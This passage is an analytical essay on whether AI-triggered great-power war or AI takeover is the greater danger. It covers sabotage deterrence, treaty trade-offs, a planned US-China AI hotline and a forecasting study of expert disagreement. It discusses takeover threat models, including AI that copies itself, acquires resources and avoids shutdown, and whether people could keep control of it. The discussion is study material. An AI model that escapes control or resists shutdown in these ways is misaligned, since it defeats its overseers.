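Fearon describes almost the same policy but uses it as a warning. He says that if we imagine AGI having any ability that the laws of physics permit, there will be endless threats and no possible defence. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. He takes this to show that unlimited assumptions make useful policy discussion impossible. Yudkowsky would say that the policy is correct. To decide between them, we would need to know how capable and how controllable advanced AI will be.

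Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of escalation. An airstrike on a nuclear power's data centre would be an opening bid. If the targeted government thought its AI programme was vital, it could bid higher, so the attacker couldn't decide by itself how much risk to run.

Security specialists have also criticised the comparison between AI and nuclear war. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that treating AI as the equivalent of a sudden nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. A leader who sees extinction as the alternative could justify almost any military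 risk, which is a good reason to be careful with the analogy but doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn such threats into a stable system in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

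The proposal could appeal to people who fear dominance and to people who fear takeover. If the project succeeded, its owner might control everyone else, and if its owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case.

Mueller's paper is about how to deter attacks on AI programmes and suggests several objections. A rival's progress is hard to judge, so a government might attack a project that posed no threat, or wait until sabotage could no longer help.

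Small acts of sabotage are easier to hide but may achieve less. Crippling America's large and scattered AI industry would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and larger attacks could start a major war. Small attacks can also escalate. A threat to respond in kind might not deter a country that was losing the race, because it might be happy to lose its own data centres if the leader lost its data centres too.

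The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear powers are vulnerable to each other because a few warheads can do enormous damage and missile defence is very hard. Mueller cites an idea from Hendrycks and his colleagues that the United States could deliberately keep its AI infrastructure vulnerable to reassure rivals, but he doubts this would be easy because the industry has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

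Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that countries already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's projects, so governments can only choose whether to manage the threat, for example by stating which steps would provoke which responses and by building data centres far from cities. This is a reasonable argument for keeping people away from likely targets, but it doesn't show that declaring a policy of sabotage would be safer than leaving the possibility unspoken.

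Brundage offers a better reply, which is to threaten military action only as a last resort and only against a country that has broken clear safety standards. Unlike the victim of a surprise strike, a government would then know in advance what could provoke an attack and could avoid doing it. But Mueller warns that a rival also learns from an explicit red line how far it can safely go.

Brundage's answer also requires a way to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe think checking will be very difficult, because military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see industrial and military secrets. Brundage is more hopeful because advanced chips come from a few expensive factories. Inspectors might be able to locate the chips and account for most of the work done on them without seeing everything.

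Mueller also says that leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks of war. If so, limited sabotage might not escalate as easily as critics fear, but rivals would also have less reason to believe that a government would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

### One fewer takeover, three more wars

Suppose a treaty that requires its members to disable any unapproved AI training run would cut the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point but raise the risk of a great-power war by 3 points. The treaty would be worth signing only if a takeover were more than three times as bad as such a war.

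Measured by deaths alone, the answer depends mostly on the kind of war and takeover we imagine:

| Average deaths in the war | Average deaths in a takeover | Takeover compared with war | Worth signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4 billion | 40 times as bad | Yes |
| 800 million | 4 billion | 5 times as bad | Yes |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | Twice as bad | No |
| 2 billion | 8 billion | 4 times as bad | Yes |

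Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term potential might accept the treaty much more readily. If one in 50 wars and one in two takeovers led to an existential catastrophe, a takeover would be 25 times as bad on that measure.

The estimates matter as much as the values. If the treaty cut the risk of takeover by only half a point, a takeover would have to be more than six times as bad as the war to justify the treaty. The two dangers may also affect each other. If each war made a later takeover 10 percentage points more likely, the three extra wars would cancel 0.3 points of the benefit, raising the required ratio from 3 to about 4.3. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories might have the opposite effect by delaying dangerous AI. So people can rank takeover first and still reject the treaty, especially if they doubt it would work.

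Kreps favours reaching AGI faster and more openly because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments misjudge each other's AI. Brundage thinks moving fast makes companies and governments careless about safety. If both are right, a faster race would reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of takeover.

The dangers Kreps considers include secret, unreliable systems and leaders who trust AI too much, but not AI that escapes human control. She doesn't describe her proposal as a trade between war and takeover. An adviser who ignores takeover will approve every policy that prevents wars at the risk of takeover, just as one who ignores war will approve every airstrike. If a faster race prevented three wars and caused one takeover, it would be worth it only if a takeover were less than three times as bad as a war.

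Experts may also be the wrong people to decide how many wars would be as bad as one takeover. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society's decision-makers should determine which risks are acceptable. He also criticised military organisations for caring more about preserving the regime than about individual lives. By his standard, neither alignment researchers nor generals should make this decision.

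Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people each year. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is nearly four deaths per 10,000 people a year. Nuclear specialists gave nuclear catastrophe an 8% chance. If such a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, that is just over one death per 10,000 people a year. If those estimates are right, both dangers exceed Starr's limit, and a government that accepted the limit would have to reduce both, whichever ranked first.

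### Measures that reduce both dangers

Some policies should make both war and takeover less likely, so supporting them doesn't require comparing the two. Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI. He also thinks each might want the other to protect its most powerful models from theft, just as each generally prefers the other to keep its nuclear weapons secure.

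Mueller wants governments to get better at tracing cyberattacks and to make their AI infrastructure more resilient. Neither measure threatens anyone, and better tracing would also make a government less likely to blame another country for an AI system's attack.

Mueller had also recommended talks between the United States and China. In September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where China says "AI". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American wording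 doesn't mean the two governments share a fear of superhuman systems.

The channel was still only planned when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the latest official account on 10 November. He said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected Trump and Xi Jinping to advance the wider dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

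A security analyst might want this hotline so that one government could explain a false alarm before the other fired. An alignment researcher might want it so that a country could ask for help with an AI system it no longer controlled. Brundage notes that governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how easily they could miscalculate, so it is encouraging that these two are planning one before a comparable AI crisis. But he warns that a hotline could be too slow if automated systems on both sides began fighting each other, unless governments had prepared for this.

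The governments would also have to trust the messages. A country that had lost control of an AI system might hide the loss to avoid looking weak, and another might falsely claim to have lost control. The channel would therefore be much more useful if the countries agreed in advance which records they would share to support such a claim.

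## Which disagreement explains most of the gap?

Two people who both want a hotline between Washington and Beijing can still disagree about whether war or takeover is the greater danger. They may differ on whether AI systems can act for themselves, what counts as evidence, how soon very capable systems will arrive, or how bad each outcome would be. Each of these is a possible *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. The crux that explains most of the gap is the one that would bring the two rankings closest together if both sides settled it.

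### Seven candidates

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* lists six disagreements among people who see AI as a mirage, a normal technology or an autonomous power. It compares views of AI rather than rankings of disasters, so it doesn't cover disagreement over how much worse one disaster is than another, which the table adds as a seventh.

| Disagreement | What people differ about | How it could affect the ranking |
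|---|---|---|
| Agency | Whether only people act, or AI systems can too | If only people act, AI can help start a war but can't take over |
| Unit of analysis | Whether to study a model, the people using it, a company or a state | Someone who studies states will notice arms races, and someone who studies models will notice deception |
| Reference class | Which past cases AI resembles | Electricity suggests slow change, while a rival species suggests that humans could lose their place |
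| Evidence | Whether to rely on test scores, failures in real use, or thought experiments | Takeover looks less likely to someone who wants direct evidence |
| Pace | Whether inventing AI or adopting it sets the speed of change | Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes |
| Idea of safety | Whether to look for accidents, attackers or AI systems with the wrong goals | Only people who look for wrong goals will spend much time on takeover |
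| Severity | How much worse it is to lose humanity's future than to lose many lives | The more this matters, the higher takeover ranks |

Some of these disagreements lead to others. The Federation argues that many policy disputes follow from the analogies people choose, and someone who stops comparing AI to electricity will probably also change their mind about pace. Using different units of analysis can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. If an analyst says that people control a warning system in a command post, and a researcher says that nobody fully controls what a model learns in training, both can be right.

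Disagreements about agency, pace and severity are easier to compare because they affect the ranking directly, whereas those about reference classes and standards of evidence affect it only through the estimates people base on them.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, instead sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman Podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under that scheme, what counts as a catastrophe is a definitional question, when very capable AI will arrive is a factual one, whether training gives it dangerous goals is a causal one, and how bad a takeover would be is largely a moral one.

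### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to work out why they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds.

Neither group in the study represented security analysts or alignment researchers. The 11 "concerned" participants were fairly close to alignment researchers, since they were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. But the 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts from the 2022 tournament, and the organisers did not set out to recruit security analysts. They also didn't ask anyone to compare takeover with AI-triggered war. The study can therefore help explain why people disagree about the danger from AI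 itself, but it provides only weak evidence about why security analysts rank war first.

The organisers chose people who already disagreed. The sceptics had all given extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance, and the organisers expected the concerned participants to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. So the gap between these groups is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary samples.

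Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project because they had come to think some kind of takeover was more likely than a catastrophe under this definition.

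The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, a British research agency and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

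Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned side, they left out its first argument, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

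That difference can change an estimate enormously. Suppose an outcome requires five things to happen, and each has a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. All five will happen about 8% of the time. The chance of extinction is then about 8% if extinction requires all five, but about 92% if survival does. Two people could therefore be equally unsure about every step and still disagree about whether extinction is likely.

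### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Each person spent about ten minutes on most of the questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues gave each question two scores. One, the *value of information*, measures how much a person expects their estimate to change after learning the answer. In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. A question about an event she thinks will almost certainly never happen gets a low score, even if the event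 would change her estimate a lot.

The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people expect their views to be after they both learn the answer to a question. The score is negative if they expect to end up further apart.

The table shows each group's median answers to five of the questions. Because these are medians, the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned; sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it does; if it doesn't | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does; if it doesn't |
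|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory | 25%; 1% | 25%; 23% | 1%; 0.1% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5%; 2% | 40%; 19% | 0.2%; 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30%; 5% | 28%; 17% | 1%; 0.02% |
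| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%; 20% | 25%; 25% | 0.75%; 0.19% |

The question in the first row is whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find such abilities. This question reduced disagreement the most, and it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

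In one fairly typical pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise much more than the sceptic's. If they didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both participants thought the second outcome more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or 5%. Most of that would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate after several years without such a finding.

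Each group's best crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be much less worried if leading alignment researchers became less worried, but the same shift wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. If security analysts are similar, a report by a respected nuclear strategist may change their ranking more than one by an alignment researcher.

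The row about war is the most relevant to this dispute. The concerned group thought a war between major powers was almost six times as likely as the sceptics did, and such a war would have raised their median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI to 40%. The question about war was their second most informative for 2030. So the group more worried about AI itself was also more worried about war, partly because they thought war would make AI more dangerous.

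### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

The finding that evidence explains about 5% of the disagreement doesn't show that something deeper explains the rest. People can expect to change their minds only so much. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their estimate should then already be higher. The score also covers only one question at a time, and nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

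The answers were also unstable. One question asked whether AI would cause two separate disasters, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two such disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When the organisers asked for about an hour's work on a similar question, the answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. Perhaps some participants had decided that smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time.

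The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). No one seems to have repeated the exercise with security analysts.

### Fewer deaths and more time

The groups' estimates were proportionally closer for less extreme outcomes. For an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. Part of the original gap came from the sceptics' belief that some people would survive almost anything, but most of the disagreement remained.

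Participants also considered a broader set of bad outcomes, which added the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. It included harm from people misusing AI as well as from AI itself.

| Chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

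Over a thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of something terrible happening (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics), but the concerned group expected it this century and the sceptics mostly expected it later. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Both groups gave a chance of about 90% that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, so they don't seem to disagree mainly about pace. The sceptics had several reasons for expecting people to stay in charge for centuries after that. The last few per cent of tasks might be the important ones, robots might improve slowly, and people might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. Some thought AI would remain a tool, while others expected people or other AI systems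 to keep it under control. Some also thought that AI could lead to wars or other disasters that destroyed civilisation, after which humanity would recover and either control AI or stop developing it.

That last possibility is close to what worries many security analysts. Someone who expects it could rank war first without doubting that AI will become extremely powerful.

### Dividing up an invented gap

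A simple formula can show how several moderate disagreements combine into a large one. Suppose people compare the two dangers by multiplying the chance of each by how bad it would be:

R = c × t × s / w

All the chances cover the same period:

- *c* is the chance that someone builds AI capable of taking over.
- *t* is the chance that it does take over, if someone builds it.
- *s* is how many times as bad a takeover would be as an AI-triggered war.
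- *w* is the chance of an AI-triggered war.

A person ranks takeover first if R is above 1 and war first if it is below 1. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Analyst | Researcher | Researcher's figure divided by analyst's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, capable AI | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 25% |
| *t*, takeover if someone builds it | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 | 38% |
| *s*, relative severity | 1 | 10 | 10 | 38% |
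| *w*, AI-triggered war | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0% |
| **R** | **0.08** | **36** | **450** | **100%** |

The researcher's R is 450 times the analyst's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 10. The shares in the last column are based on logarithms because the inputs multiply. A factor of 10 counts as one unit and a factor of 4.5 as about 0.65, so the whole gap (10 × 10 × 4.5) is about 2.65 units. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

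If the analyst adopts only one of the researcher's figures, war still ranks first. R rises to 0.36 with the researcher's *c*, and to 0.8 with *t* or *s*. Adopting any two of the figures puts takeover first, with an R of 3.6 if one of them is *c* and 8 if they are *t* and *s*. An alignment researcher could therefore persuade the analyst about agency alone, or about severity alone, without changing the analyst's ranking.

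To rank takeover first, the analyst's R has to grow by a factor of 12.5. Raising *c* alone can't achieve this, because even certainty that capable AI is coming would raise R only to 0.4. Raising *t* alone to more than 25% would be enough, and so would raising *s* alone, if takeover were judged more than 12.5 times as bad as war. Someone who measures disasters by lost potential might easily judge it that much worse.

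But the answer depends heavily on the starting numbers. If the analyst had begun with a *t* of 0.03 instead of 0.02, the researcher's view of severity alone would have reversed the ranking. An analyst who plans only ten years ahead might put *c* at 0.02, and then pace would explain much more of the gap.

Giving both people the same *w* is also an assumption. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group thought a great-power war was more likely than the sceptics did. If alignment researchers also have a higher *w* than security analysts, their R is lower than in the table, and the other disagreements must explain even more of the gap. But the forecast covered war from any cause, and nobody has measured how much of that risk either profession attributes to AI.

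### Agency, pace or severity?

Some good evidence supports disagreement about pace as the explanation. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, while the median concerned participant gave 43%. This question was more informative for the concerned group than any of the questions about 2030. But ten participants thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. So even if participants agreed on how fast AI will change the economy, they would still disagree about much of the danger.

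An earlier result is also evidence against pace as the main explanation. When participants in the 2022 tournament assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the AI specialists' estimate of extinction from AI was still about six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption. If they had disagreed mainly about when such systems would arrive, the assumption should have narrowed the gap much more.

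Severity alone can change the ranking. In the tournament, the same superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the top risk for catastrophe and AI as the top risk for extinction. But severity can't explain why people give such different probabilities for the same event, as the groups in the collaboration did for one that kills 60% of humanity. There is no direct evidence that security analysts and alignment researchers differ on how much worse a takeover would be. A factor of ten is a guess, though a plausible one if researchers care more about the distant future.

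The best evidence for agency comes from the collaboration's three questions about how AI might cause extinction by 2100:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People cause it by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

Doubts about whether AI will be powerful enough, or whether anything could kill everyone, should lower all three estimates. But the groups were much closer on misuse, where people supply the intention. If the 17-fold gap on misuse roughly measures those shared doubts, a further factor of about 36 remains in the gap on intentional extinction by AI, or a little over half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. This remainder probably reflects disagreement about whether AI would form the aim of killing everyone and whether people could stop it.

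This calculation is approximate. The concerned group may have given misuse a low probability because they expected AI to take over before anyone could misuse it so badly. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than takeover.

The sceptics' answers to the other questions also show that signs of AI acting for itself would have worried them much more than signs of skill. Their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would have risen from 0.1% to about 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, or if AI had intentionally swung an election by itself. It would have risen to only 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems, and to 0.2% if a robot could build a complicated model car from written instructions.

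However, "agency" covers two doubts, whether AI systems would pursue their own aims and whether people would fail to stop them. In Field's survey, safety researchers differed from other experts far more on the second. Karger also describes differences that are largely about how people would cope. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, he found that sceptics expect more gradual change and see the world as more resilient, and that the groups disagree about whether people can coordinate and regulate AI.

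To include this distinction in the invented figures, suppose the analyst gives a 40% chance that a capable AI would try to take over and a 5% chance that it would succeed if it tried, while the researcher gives 50% and 40%. Multiplying each pair gives the 2% and 20% in the table, and almost all of the tenfold difference comes from their estimates of whether people could stop the AI. For someone who is certain that AI is only a tool, *t* and R are both zero, and agency explains the whole ranking.

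Disagreement about *t* probably explains most of the gap, in particular disagreement about whether people could keep control of very capable AI. The evidence for this is moderately good for the AI experts and forecasters in these studies. It is weak for security analysts because nobody has asked them, and severity could easily matter just as much to their ranking.

The disagreement about control could also stem from one about evidence. The concerned group might rate the danger lower if they trusted long theoretical arguments less. But one commenter on the Institute's summary suggested that the group may make long arguments because of what they already believe. People who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect the past to continue can point to it as evidence. The Institute would like to find out whether the same people also trust long arguments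 on other subjects, which would help decide between these explanations.

Security analysts' estimates of *c*, *t*, *s* and *w* could show that disagreement about control doesn't explain most of the gap. If their estimate of *t* were close to the alignment researchers', control could not explain the difference in rankings. If most of them ranked takeover first once they assumed that very capable AI would arrive within their planning period, disagreement about pace would be the better explanation. If they accepted the researchers' probabilities but still ranked war first, the disagreement would be about severity.
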